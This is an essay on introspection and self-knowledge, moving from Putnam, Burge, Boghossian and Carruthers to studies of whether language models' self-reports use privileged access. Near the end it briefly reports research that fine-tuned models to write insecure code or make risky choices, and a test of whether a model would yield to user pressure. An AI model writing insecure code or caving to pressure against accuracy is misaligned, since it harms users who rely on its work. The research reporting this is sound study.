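The more serious objection is that Putnam's conclusion depends on what "meaning" stands for. Both Oscars understand "water" as the clear liquid that falls as rain and that people drink, so in one sense they may grasp the same meaning and differ only in reference. Putnam wrote that they understood the term differently, but his evidence was that the word was true of different things. Someone who distinguishes meaning from reference can accept everything about the two liquids and conclude only that reference is not in the head. In a later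 passage, which appears in a college exercise titled *Problem Set 06*, Putnam recalled that he had been unsure whether the lesson was that word meanings are not in the mind at all.

Putnam's Twin Earth argument does not refute James's example of "man". Putnam stipulated that the two Oscars are inwardly alike, whereas James claimed that a speaker feels a difference between two uses of the word. The argument shows that reference can vary while everything inward stays the same, which leaves open whether a change in meaning sometimes brings an inward change.

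### One diary on two planets

Tyler Burge argued that a person's thoughts depend on her community. In one of his examples, a person who grew up where everyone used "arthritis" for all rheumatoid ailments would not share our concept of arthritis. It seems to follow that a person might have to investigate her surroundings to find out what she is thinking, but Burge denied this.

*Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) explains that Burge modelled his answer on Descartes's "I am thinking". Nobody can make the judgement "I am thinking that writing requires concentration" without thereby thinking that writing requires concentration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to writing, since anyone who writes "I am thinking that water is wet" must also write "water is wet". The judgement thus inherits its content from the thought it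 contains, and whatever gives the thought its content also gives the judgement its content.

Suppose Ruth lives on Earth and writes in her diary in 2010, "I am thinking that water is good for the skin." Her thought and her report of it are both about H2O. One night someone moves her to Twin Earth without her knowledge. Most philosophers who accept these arguments agree that she will acquire the local concept if she stays long enough. By 2030 her thoughts are about XYZ. When she writes the same sentence again, it is also true, because the content of the report has changed along with the thought, so she cannot get an entry of this kind wrong on either planet.

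In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Boghossian used a case of this kind, known as slow switching, to ask whether such a person knows what she is thinking. He pointed out that someone who sees a dime in his hand can normally know it is a dime without ruling out every conceivable forgery. But if there are many counterfeits in his neighbourhood, he has to rule them out, even if he has never heard of them. Ruth is in a similar position because she has lived on both planets. To know that her thought in 2030 is about XYZ rather than H2O, she would need evidence from chemistry or about her journey, and she has neither.

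If a friend asks her in 2030 whether she is thinking the same thing she thought in 2010, she will say yes, and she will be wrong. Both of her diary entries are true, but she cannot tell that they differ in content.

Burge would say that she doesn't need to. He thought people could know that they have a thought without knowing a lot about it. The disagreement is over whether knowing what one thinks includes being able to tell it from what one might easily have thought instead. A hiker lost in fog who thinks "I am here" can't be wrong, but she doesn't know where she is. If Ruth knew her thought only as the hiker knows her position, Burge would have shown that she has very little self-knowledge. Ruth seems to know more than that, since she can say that she is thinking of the stuff in the bath and not of gin. But Burge's argument does not explain this ability, because it does not come from the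 self-verifying form of her judgement.

Boghossian also argued that if Ruth has forgotten nothing and still cannot say tomorrow what she was thinking today, then she never knew it. This argument is less convincing, since if the move makes her lose a concept, she may also lose something she knew earlier, much as she would by forgetting.

His other objection, which matters more for introspective reports, is that Burge's guarantee covers only a judgement that contains the thought it describes. It does not cover "I believe that writing requires concentration" or "I fear that it does", since a person can make either judgement falsely. Nor does it cover "I just now thought that writing requires concentration". The reader who was stopped at "bank" was reporting how she had understood the word a moment earlier, so her report could be false.

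Boghossian considered three ways people might know their own thoughts, and found problems with each. People don't generally infer their thoughts from their behaviour, because someone who thinks "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias" knows it at once, before the thought has affected what she does. They also can't know their thoughts simply by inspecting them. He imagined coins of the same metal, size and design that differ in value only because they come from different mints. Nobody could learn the value of such a coin by looking at it, and he thought that the content of a thought likewise depends on its relations to other things. The problem would remain even if the thinker's surroundings made no difference to that content. If a thought is about water and not gin because of its causes and effects, as in theories like Russell's, the thinker can't discover them by examining that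 thought alone.

The remaining possibility is that people know their thoughts without any evidence, the way they know that "I am here now" is true. Boghossian doubted this because people know more about their thoughts when they pay attention, adults report their thoughts better than children do, and everyone is sometimes wrong about their own thoughts.

He called the result a paradox and admitted that he could not see the way out, but he did not conclude that people are ignorant of their own minds. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Content and Justification*, he still held this view when he wrote the introduction to his collected papers. *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism are Compatible* (Gallegos 2015) reports that many philosophers have found ways to block the slow-switching argument. Another reply, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, is that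 comparing the contents of one's thoughts is at least as much of a problem for theories on which content does not depend on the thinker's surroundings.

### Saying what one meant

A speaker can still say what she means. According to McCullagh, the American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a speaker knows what she is stating because she can say when it would be true. For example, her utterance of "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy. Ruth could do the same for "water" on either planet. But the formula is not much help with an ambiguous word, because it repeats the word: "She climbed the bank" is true if and only if she climbed the bank. The reader of "bank" tells us more by saying she took it to mean the side of the river.

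Putnam's argument gives no reason to doubt her, because it depends on two liquids that nobody in 1750 could have told apart, whereas any competent speaker of English can tell a riverside from a financial firm. Kripke's sceptic could ask what she means by "riverside", but he could ask the same about the words of any observer who claimed to know better.

Wittgenstein distinguished "I meant this" from "I thought of this as I said it." The second statement, which he compared to "It reminded me of …", refers to something that happened at the time. The first explains the word, and other people can check it against what the speaker goes on to do. If a reader says that by "bank" she meant the riverside and then asks what interest rate it pays, they will doubt her. If nothing she does conflicts with her explanation, she can truthfully say both that she meant the side of the river and that nothing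 came into her mind when she read the word.

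## The present dispute over direct access to one's own thoughts

A speaker who is right about what she meant may still have had to infer it. In *The Opacity of Mind*, Carruthers (2011) extends this idea to most of a person's thoughts. He thinks people infer these thoughts from their own inner speech and mental images, much as they infer other people's thoughts from what those people say and do.

In the book's preface, Carruthers assumes that individual beliefs and desires are real brain states built out of concepts. Titchener thought there was nothing behind the images except habit, but Carruthers thinks there is a thought behind the inner sentence, and that the person who reports it can get it wrong.

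### From an inner sentence to a thought

Suppose a woman is walking past a baker's and the words "I should get some bread" run through her head. According to Carruthers, a process she is unaware of produced the words, and the words themselves are a sensory event, rather like hearing a voice. Once she attends to them, her brain makes them available to many of its systems at once, including the faculty people use to work out what others are thinking, which psychologists call mindreading. This faculty receives the inner sentence but not the decision that produced it.

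It then interprets the sentence much as it would a friend's remark. From the grammar, the tone and the situation, it quickly infers, for example, that she has decided to buy bread. The same words could have expressed a vague wish, or a memory of what her husband said at breakfast. She does not notice any choice between these interpretations, and it seems to her that she simply knows what she has decided.

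Carruthers explains this impression by two rules that he thinks the mindreading faculty follows: if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it, and if she thinks she is not, she is not. The rules save effort in understanding other people. When a friend says she is annoyed, the listener need only judge whether she is sincere, not whether she has mistaken her own mood.

Friends can lie, however, so when a remark is doubtful or important, the listener slows down, considers other interpretations, and becomes aware that she is interpreting. Carruthers thinks this hardly ever happens with her own inner speech, because the rules do not allow for her being mistaken about it. He adds that they keep her from noticing when her inner speech is ambiguous. If she says to herself "I must go to the bank", she does not think of a riverbank. This fits his theory, but we should also expect it if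 she knew the meaning before the words came.

The philosopher Alex Byrne, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, pointed out that the two rules explain why people think they cannot be wrong about their own minds. This is different from thinking that they know their minds without interpretation. A person can look at something and judge it to be red without interpreting anything and still be wrong, and interpretation can be very reliable if the evidence is good. So even if Carruthers is right, people may know their own thoughts much better than anyone else does.

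Carruthers exempts sensory experience and some feelings, such as a present liking for something, from his theory. He thinks we need interpretation to know what we are judging, wanting or deciding, and also to understand speech, whether inner or outer. The woman may hear "bread" as already meaning bread, with no step she could notice, but on his view her brain still had to get from the sound to the meaning.

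### Essays against one's own opinion

Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people misreport what they currently think. In a typical one, psychologists get students who oppose a rise in tuition fees to write an essay in favour of it. Some students believe they had little choice, while others sign a statement that they freely agreed to take part. When the psychologists ask for their opinions afterwards, only the students who think they chose freely report weaker opposition, or even support, although their essays are usually no better argued than the others'.

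These students seem to be relieving their discomfort at having done something bad. If the psychologists first ask how important the issue is, the students call it unimportant, although they rated it highly a few weeks earlier, and then report the same opposition as before. Carruthers thinks they try out possible answers in their heads, give the one that feels best, and take it to be what they believe. He argues that if they could inspect their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

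Carruthers's argument depends on the students' opinions staying the same while their reports change. But the students might have changed their minds. A student who feels bad about her essay has a motive to reconsider when someone asks for her opinion, and she could then report her new opinion correctly. People often make up their minds only when asked, so his claim that the question could not plausibly produce a new belief is weaker than he suggests.

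Some philosophers accept that people interpret themselves in these cases but think that at other times they know their thoughts directly. Carruthers objects that nobody has explained when each method operates. The students were dealing with ordinary opinions and had every reason to pay attention to them, so direct access should have worked if it ever does. The challenge is fair, but people could have both methods even if nobody yet knows what determines which one they use.

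One philosopher who commented on Carruthers's summary of the book raised a different problem. A woman who hears herself say inwardly that university fees should not rise has evidence that she believes this only if her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. To find out that it does, she would need some other way of knowing what she believes. Carruthers could reply that the mindreading faculty infers her belief from her inner speech automatically, without first checking that the inference is safe. This explains how she forms an opinion about what she believes, but it explains less clearly why that opinion counts as knowledge.

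### Stockings, jam and altered answers

In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, published in 1977, 52 shoppers chose among four identical pairs and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people looked from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen most of the pairs.

Ben Newell and David Shanks later argued that position may have affected only the order in which people examined the stockings. If so, the shoppers' denials that position mattered are weaker evidence against introspection than they seem. A shopper who chose the last pair because she found it slightly better could truthfully say so, even though she would not know why it had seemed better.

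Choice blindness is harder to explain in this way, because the person defends something she did not choose. After the experiment with photographs of faces, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested shoppers in a supermarket. The shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and sampled it again while explaining their choice. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so the experimenters could turn it over and serve the rejected one. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

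The same group later tried the trick on moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire, then asked them to read out some of their answers and defend them. A concealed patch of paper had reversed two of the statements, so someone who had agreed that government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden might now seem to have agreed that it should be permitted. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements.

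These people were wrong about an opinion they had given a few minutes earlier, but they understood the altered sentence, since they could hardly have argued for permitting surveillance without understanding "permitted". Errors about causes also do not show errors about meanings. A shopper may wrongly think she chose stockings for their softness and still know what she means by "soft". To draw his conclusion from these studies, Carruthers has to show that people use the same method to report what they mean as they use to report their past opinions and the causes of their choices.

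People can also do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013. For some choices, an interviewer guided participants back through the moment of choosing, asking about details without suggesting answers. Participants then noticed 80% of the switches, compared with about a third without the guidance. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can become aware of how they decide. However, going back over a choice also refreshes the memory of the chosen face, which might be enough to expose the switch. The experiment shows that people can often report more than they do when simply asked why, but not that the guided participants found the real causes of their choices.

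### Two listeners to the news in French

Carruthers's opponents argue that thinking has an experienced character of its own, which people can be aware of just as they are of a sound. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. Strawson thought that their experiences obviously differ, and that part of the difference is Jacques's experience of understanding.

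Defenders of cognitive phenomenology hold that no combination of sensory experiences can account for it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* explains. A critic can accept that two experiences differ but argue that the difference is sensory. The article also describes an expert and a novice looking at the same bird. Philosophers tend to agree that the two can have different visual experiences, but disagree about how the expert's knowledge produces the difference.

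In 2011 Jesse Prinz argued, as did Michael Tye and Briggs Wright, that sensory and emotional differences are enough to explain how Jacques's experience differs from Jack's. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears an unbroken stream. If the news is about a flood, Jacques may also picture the water, feel alarmed and start to comment on it silently. On this view, removing all of these would leave nothing of his experience of understanding.

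Strawson's example is open to that reply because it keeps only the outward sounds the same. A stricter comparison uses one listener and a sentence like "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. She can hear it either way with the same words and rhythm. Prinz could still say that she pictures a long drive in one case and a crowded kitchen in the other. If she says that she pictured nothing, the two sides face a question that Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists left unresolved, whether a report of no imagery shows that there was none.

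In The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017), Michelle Montague says that we must either accept that this experience exists or deny that there is any conscious thought, and she finds the denial incredible. Carruthers comes close to that denial, concluding that there are hardly any kinds of conscious thought. He means that people judge and decide without being conscious of the judgements and decisions themselves. Montague's choice will therefore trouble people who find his conclusion absurd, but he has already offered an explanation of why they would find it absurd.

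### Pitt on telling one thought from another

Strawson's example invites readers to notice an experience, and some say that they cannot find it. Pitt (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, therefore offered an argument that does not depend on finding it:

1. People can identify their conscious thoughts immediately, without observation or inference.
2. They could not do this unless each kind of conscious thought had an experienced character that differs from every sensation and every other thought, and that makes it the thought it is.
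3. So each kind of conscious thought has such a character.

Pitt based the argument on a comparison with sight. The philosopher Fred Dretske had pointed out that people can pick a thing out from its surroundings by how it looks without knowing what it is. To see that an apple is rotten, someone has to pick it out and also believe, because of how it looks, that it is rotten. Pitt thinks that someone who knows she is thinking that snow is cold likewise picks out the thought by what it is like to have it, and believes on that basis that it is the thought that snow is cold.

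A green apple can look brown in a bad light, but an after-image that looks orange is orange. Pitt argues that a conscious thought is like the after-image in this respect. Because it is also part of experience, it cannot appear to be one thought and really be another. He concludes that whatever allows a person to recognize a thought must be what makes it that thought. He accepts that people can still form false beliefs about their thoughts when they are inattentive or confused.

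The second premise is the most open to doubt. Most people can say what month they were born in without inferring it or having a special experience of that month. A brain might similarly produce a correct belief about a thought whenever the thought occurs, without any experience of the thought. Pitt would object that this does not explain how someone can attend to her thought and recognize it. But the two sides disagree about whether people do that or only find themselves with a correct belief.

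Eric Lormand had suggested that the recognition rests on the images, bodily sensations or inner utterances that accompany a thought, and that any experience that goes with the thought belongs to them. Pitt answered that a thought might still need such an accompaniment to be conscious, in which case there would be something it is like to think it. That reply supports only the weaker claim that conscious thoughts always come with some experience. Ambiguous words give Pitt better evidence for the stronger claim that thoughts have an experience of their own, since "I'll wait at the bank" can sound the same inwardly whether the speaker means a riverbank or a financial bank.

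Carruthers rejects the first premise. Pitt argued that introspective knowledge cannot always depend on inference, because a person would have to infer what she was thinking from something else she knew about her mind, infer that from something further, and so on without end. Carruthers can avoid this regress because he lets interpretation start from inner speech and images, which he thinks people know without interpretation. On his view, the person also need not be aware of the inference.

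Byrne defends a way of knowing one's beliefs that requires neither a special experience nor an inner sentence. To find out whether she believes that whales are mammals, a person can ask whether whales are mammals. If she concludes that they are, she can infer that she believes it. Carruthers replied that if her answer comes in inner speech, she is only expressing a belief, and that if it comes without inner speech, she needs an inner sense to detect it. Byrne saw no reason for an inner sense here, since nobody thinks that people need one to draw conclusions from premises in the rest of their reasoning.

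The reader of "They tied up the boat and climbed the bank" could do something similar. If asked how she took the word "bank", she could work out from the scene that the people climbed the ground beside the water, and give that as the meaning. She would learn from this how she understands the sentence now, but not whether she understood it the same way a moment earlier.

### Thoughts caught by a beeper

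The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tried to find out how often people have thoughts without words or images. His participants carry a device that beeps at random while they go about their day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer questions them about it within a day. Hurlburt calls this Descriptive Experience Sampling.

Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, used the method with 30 students and took ten moments from each. Inner seeing occurred in 34% of the moments, inner speech in 26%, feelings in 26%, particular attention to some sensory quality in 22%, and what they called unsymbolized thinking in 22%. A moment could contain more than one of these, and individuals differed greatly.

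In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) described such thinking as the experience of an explicit, specific thought with no experience of words, images or any other symbols. One participant, Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She reported no words and no picture of Julio or either vehicle. Another participant noticed the sound of her dragging foot and thought that it sounded like an old lady. In a reply to a critic, Hurlburt and Akhter stressed that, although she had used no words, she could distinguish this thought from the thought that she herself sounded like an old lady.

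If such reports are accurate, they support Pitt, who holds in *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content* (2011) that a conscious thought requires none of the familiar kinds of sensory experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the reports are accurate enough to rely on. He and Hurlburt interviewed a young woman they called Melanie, and in 2007 they published the interviews along with their disagreements.

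Schwitzgebel thinks people often describe even their present experience badly. Americans in the 1950s commonly said they dreamed in black and white, while later generations said they dreamed in colour. He suspects that films and television changed people's opinions about their dreams more than the dreams themselves. Someone with a beeper also has to remember a moment that has just passed, and may fill gaps with what she expects or what the interviewer seems to want. Abigail could have said "truck?" to herself and forgotten it before she picked up her notebook.

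Hurlburt agrees that people's general claims about their minds are unreliable. He answers that he asks participants about one moment at a time, avoids suggesting what they might have experienced, and trains them over several days to separate what they experienced from what they assume. Hurlburt and colleagues (2021) also compared the method with questionnaires and reported that the questionnaires gave frequencies of inner experience two to four times as high as the beeper did. They took this as a reason for caution about questionnaires. The difference shows that the method affects the answers, but agreement with some independent measure would be needed to show that the beeper's results are accurate.

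Carruthers (2009) held in *How we know our own minds* that people always know their unsymbolized thoughts by fast, unconscious interpretation. The woman with the dragging foot heard the sound, and her mindreading faculty may have been able to infer the thought from what she heard and did. Abigail's case is harder to explain this way, because nothing in her report would serve as a sign of a pickup truck. Carruthers could appeal to her memory of arranging the ride, but that memory would explain equally well why she really was wondering about the truck.

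In *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique proposed that the brain begins to prepare a silent sentence and then abandons it, so that the person is aware of what the sentence would have conveyed but never hears it. If they are right, wordless thinking still depends on the processes that produce speech, but the person has a meaning in mind before any sign of it appears.

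### Testing a report about "bank"

When a reader says she took "bank" to mean a riverside, Pitt thinks she recognizes her thought by what it is like to have it, while Carruthers thinks she identifies it by interpreting her inner speech and her situation. Both expect her to answer quickly and to find the answer obvious. She may well be right on either account, so her accuracy does not show which account is correct.

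If a single faculty interprets everyone's thoughts, including one's own, people in whom it is damaged should have trouble knowing their own thoughts as well as other people's. In 1994 Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith gave beepers to three adults with Asperger syndrome, who reported mostly mental pictures when the beepers sounded. Some philosophers took this as a sign that they could still introspect, despite any trouble understanding others. But Carruthers allows direct knowledge of pictures, so the study tests his view only if it shows whether they could report their judgements and decisions. Three people's descriptions of mostly visual experiences are not enough to show this.

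An experiment on ambiguous words could address meaning more directly. The experimenter might tell someone a story about a river, say "He waited by the bank," and then test which meaning the listener had understood by checking whether he recognizes "water" faster than "money". Before asking him what he had taken "bank" to mean, the experimenter would show him a photograph of a cashier and lead him to think it had been part of the story. If he then reported that he had taken the word to mean a financial firm, although his reaction times indicated a riverbank, he would probably have based his report on the misleading photograph.

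If the listener correctly reported the river despite the photograph, direct access would become more plausible. Carruthers could still say that she had interpreted a faint picture of water left over from the story. To answer him, the experimenter would need to know that she had no such picture in mind, and could find this out only from her own report.

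## Whether a language model's self-reports use information an observer lacks

A psychologist who wants to know whether someone pictured water on hearing "bank" has to ask. With a language model, researchers can record every activation and compare the model's reports with the record. But they still have to decide what a report should describe, and how to tell whether the model drew on its own state or inferred the answer from the text, as any reader could.

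### Words, features and content

The obvious counterpart of a sign is a visible word, which the model receives as a token and any reader can see.

A simple procedure can detect some features of a model's activations, such as the norm (the length of the vector), without finding out what the activations convey. Activations also carry content. For example, the activation at "bank" differs depending on whether the sentence mentioned a boat or a cheque, and later layers use this difference to make some continuations more likely than others. Content in this sense is only information that the model computes with, but it is the closest thing in a model to what a word means in its sentence.

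A report can depend on some feature of an activation without depending on its content. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's norm passes some threshold. If tampering usually raises the norm, the rule will usually be right, even though it ignores what the activation conveys. A person who can say only that something odd happened at "bank" makes roughly this kind of report. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, think that models detect injected concepts in a similar way.

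A model can also give a wrong report when its activations contain the information needed for a correct one. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, which is chance, while a simple classifier that read the activations found the sentence 98.3% of the time.

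The comparison with James, Stout and Hoernlé fails beyond this point because all three were describing conscious experience. James's fringe is something a person feels, and it disappears when she stops to inspect it, whereas a recorded activation stays the same however long a researcher studies it. Stout called understanding a mode of consciousness, but an activation can carry information whether or not anything is conscious. Hoernlé's claim was about what is at the centre of a person's awareness, whereas a model's "attention" is a weighted sum that mixes in information from earlier words, and a large weight does not make a word prominent to anyone. The idea of a sign also fits the model badly. When a reader hears "bank" inwardly, the sound conveys something to her, but a norm conveys something only to the researcher who measures it, unless a later part of the model uses it.

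Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate dispute. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate two people's messages without encountering the things they write about. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms because he had it from a community that used it for them. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on Putnam's tradition to argue that the text a model learns from also has a history that connects it with the world, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. An opponent can answer that Putnam intended to use the word as other people did, and that it is unclear whether a model intends anything. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, researchers could not discover what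 "elm" refers to in a model's output by examining the model's activations, any more than Putnam could by examining his concept.

### What counts as introspection in a model

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed an undemanding definition under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

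Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done. They attributed this description to imitation of human self-reports and did not count it as introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan did accept a case involving temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a high temperature, unlikely words come up more often. When they asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. But it could sometimes judge correctly whether the setting was high or low by considering what it had just written. The temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the answer, so this met their definition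 of introspection. They point out that some theories of human introspection also describe people as interpreting themselves by the methods they use on others. Carruthers's account of beliefs and decisions is one such theory.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected that the definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and correctly says that he has a fever, his internal state has helped cause his report, but he has not introspected. They proposed that introspection must yield information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

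Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a further test, a model judging its own temperature did no better than another model that saw the same request and sentence.

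The first result is convincing evidence that the models were judging the style of the sentence. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because no method did better than chance and there was little room for an advantage to appear. Temperature is also an odd thing to expect a model to report. Software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so it doesn't affect the activations until the first word has been chosen. The model could gain an advantage only by detecting that its text contained words it had given low probabilities.

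Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used another definition, on which a model introspects if it can access facts about itself that do not follow from its training data alone. A model's statement that it is bad at three-digit multiplication could qualify if its training included no feedback on its mistakes. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), finds this definition too weak, since a model might learn such a fact by reading its own output. He prefers to require that the model have an advantage over a third party.

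Singh and colleagues accept that requirement and add that an introspective report must come from a representation of the model's own state as such, for example a representation of its answer as a guess. A model that judges a film review to be hostile uses its activations, as it does in every task, yet nobody thinks it is introspecting. They draw a similar distinction between computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while some programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

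It is hard to test whether a model's reports come from a genuine monitor of its states, because the rule about the norm could be just as accurate. Singh and colleagues suggest raising the norm without tampering, and tampering without raising the norm, to see whether the reports follow the norm or the tampering. They would also look for signs that the model uses the supposed representation elsewhere, for example to hedge a doubtful answer. They admit they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

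Their standard also requires more than some theories attribute to human introspection. Carruthers, for example, holds that people have no special faculty for inspecting their own decisions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge such theories and say they are criticizing only the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models about the responses they would give to particular prompts. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and was asked for the second character of its response, the right answer would be "u". The model had to answer without writing any chain of thought, and the experimenters compared its answer with what it produced when given the prompt by itself. Other questions asked whether it would give an odd or an even number, or whether it would choose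 the more wealth-seeking of two options.

At first the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. The experimenters then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of prompts held back from training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The main test was whether another model, given the same information, could predict a model's behaviour as well as that model could. GPT-4o, trained on as many examples of Llama 70B's behaviour as Llama itself, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. General ability cannot explain the gap, because it also appeared in the other direction. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while a Llama model trained to predict GPT-4o was correct 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close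 the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The models' self-predictions also reflected how likely their different answers were. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about the others. Yet training in self-prediction reduced Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training one model to predict another reduced the error only to 21.3.

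In perhaps their best experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered other prompts too. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new ones. If it had relied on a memorized description of its earlier behaviour, it would have predicted the old answers more often.

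Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing the answer it would give and then reading off the letter. That would explain why the models could not beat guessing the most common answer when asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a whole review or story is too long to compute before the first word. The models also lacked an advantage on some short questions. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time.

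Whether Llama's advantage amounts to privileged access depends on what an observer may do. GPT-4o had only examples to work from. Someone with access to Llama could simply give it the prompt and read the answer. This is easy and almost certain to give the right result, and Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks therefore have no practical use. Under the definition that Song, Lederman and colleagues proposed, taken literally, Llama would have no advantage over such a person, yet they cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access. It is reasonable to say that Llama had information that GPT-4o lacked, and that a third party could have obtained it by asking Llama a different question.

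The "Fuji" question also shows that such a report can disclose little about meaning. The letter "u" is part of a word's spelling, so a model that gives it has described a sign. The question about wealth-seeking is closer to meaning, because the model has to judge whether its choice would be wealth-seeking. But both questions are about what the model would do with a prompt, so a correct answer does not show how it is interpreting a word now.

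### Judging sentences

Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right and treat the answer as evidence of the grammar in the speaker's head. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether language models' answers can also be treated as evidence of the models' internal grammar. They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep".

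A model gives every sentence a probability, which researchers can calculate without asking it anything. For sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct measure of its preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

ΔDirect is positive if the model is more likely to produce S₁ than the other sentence, and it increases with the strength of that preference. The experimenters also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, and calculated a second measure of preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. If a model's answers depend on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should correlate more closely with its own ΔDirect than with another model's ΔDirect.

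But even without privileged access, a model's answers might fit its own probabilities best because other models are less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. If a model has privileged access, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a model that differs from it only in this way.

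They found no such effect in 21 openly available models, ranging in size from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models were good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by either measure. But on the 294 pairs that produced some disagreement, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and a model's answers fitted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. The result was the same when the models had to say which of two words better continued a passage. Some passages were nonsense or random words, so the models could not agree merely because they all knew the right answer.

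This is good evidence that a model doesn't judge sentences by consulting the probabilities it uses to write them. It is weaker evidence about introspection, because the questions were about English and not about the model. A linguist who rejects a sentence may be recalling a rule she learned at university, but she could still be able to tell us how the sentence strikes her.

Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that Llama's advantage in predicting itself need not come from introspection. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between the two models, but it is weaker against the test in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed, because the old and new versions were similar and the predictions still matched the new version's behaviour better. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to report on themselves, which Song, Mahowald and Hu did not do, so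 the two groups tested different things.

### Learned tendencies and hidden weights

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code or make risky decisions, then asked the models about themselves. According to Song, Mahowald and Hu, a model trained on insecure code could produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure."

The statement is true, but the model may have produced it without examining anything. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the model's original training text already connected unsafe code with admissions of writing it. Fine-tuning that made the code more likely could then have made the admission more likely too. Anyone who looked at the fine-tuning examples could have predicted the tendency. The result therefore supports learned self-description, an ability to describe one's own tendencies that comes from training, but does not establish privileged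 access.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to have tendencies that nobody could guess. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The experimenters invented 100 people, each choosing among things of one type, such as flats, refrigerators or holidays. They described each option by five quantities and, for each person, gave each quantity a random weight between −100 and 100. A buyer with a weight of 80 for a refrigerator's capacity and −60 for its noise would tend to pick large, quiet ones. The experimenters then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices that followed from such weights, without showing the models the weights.

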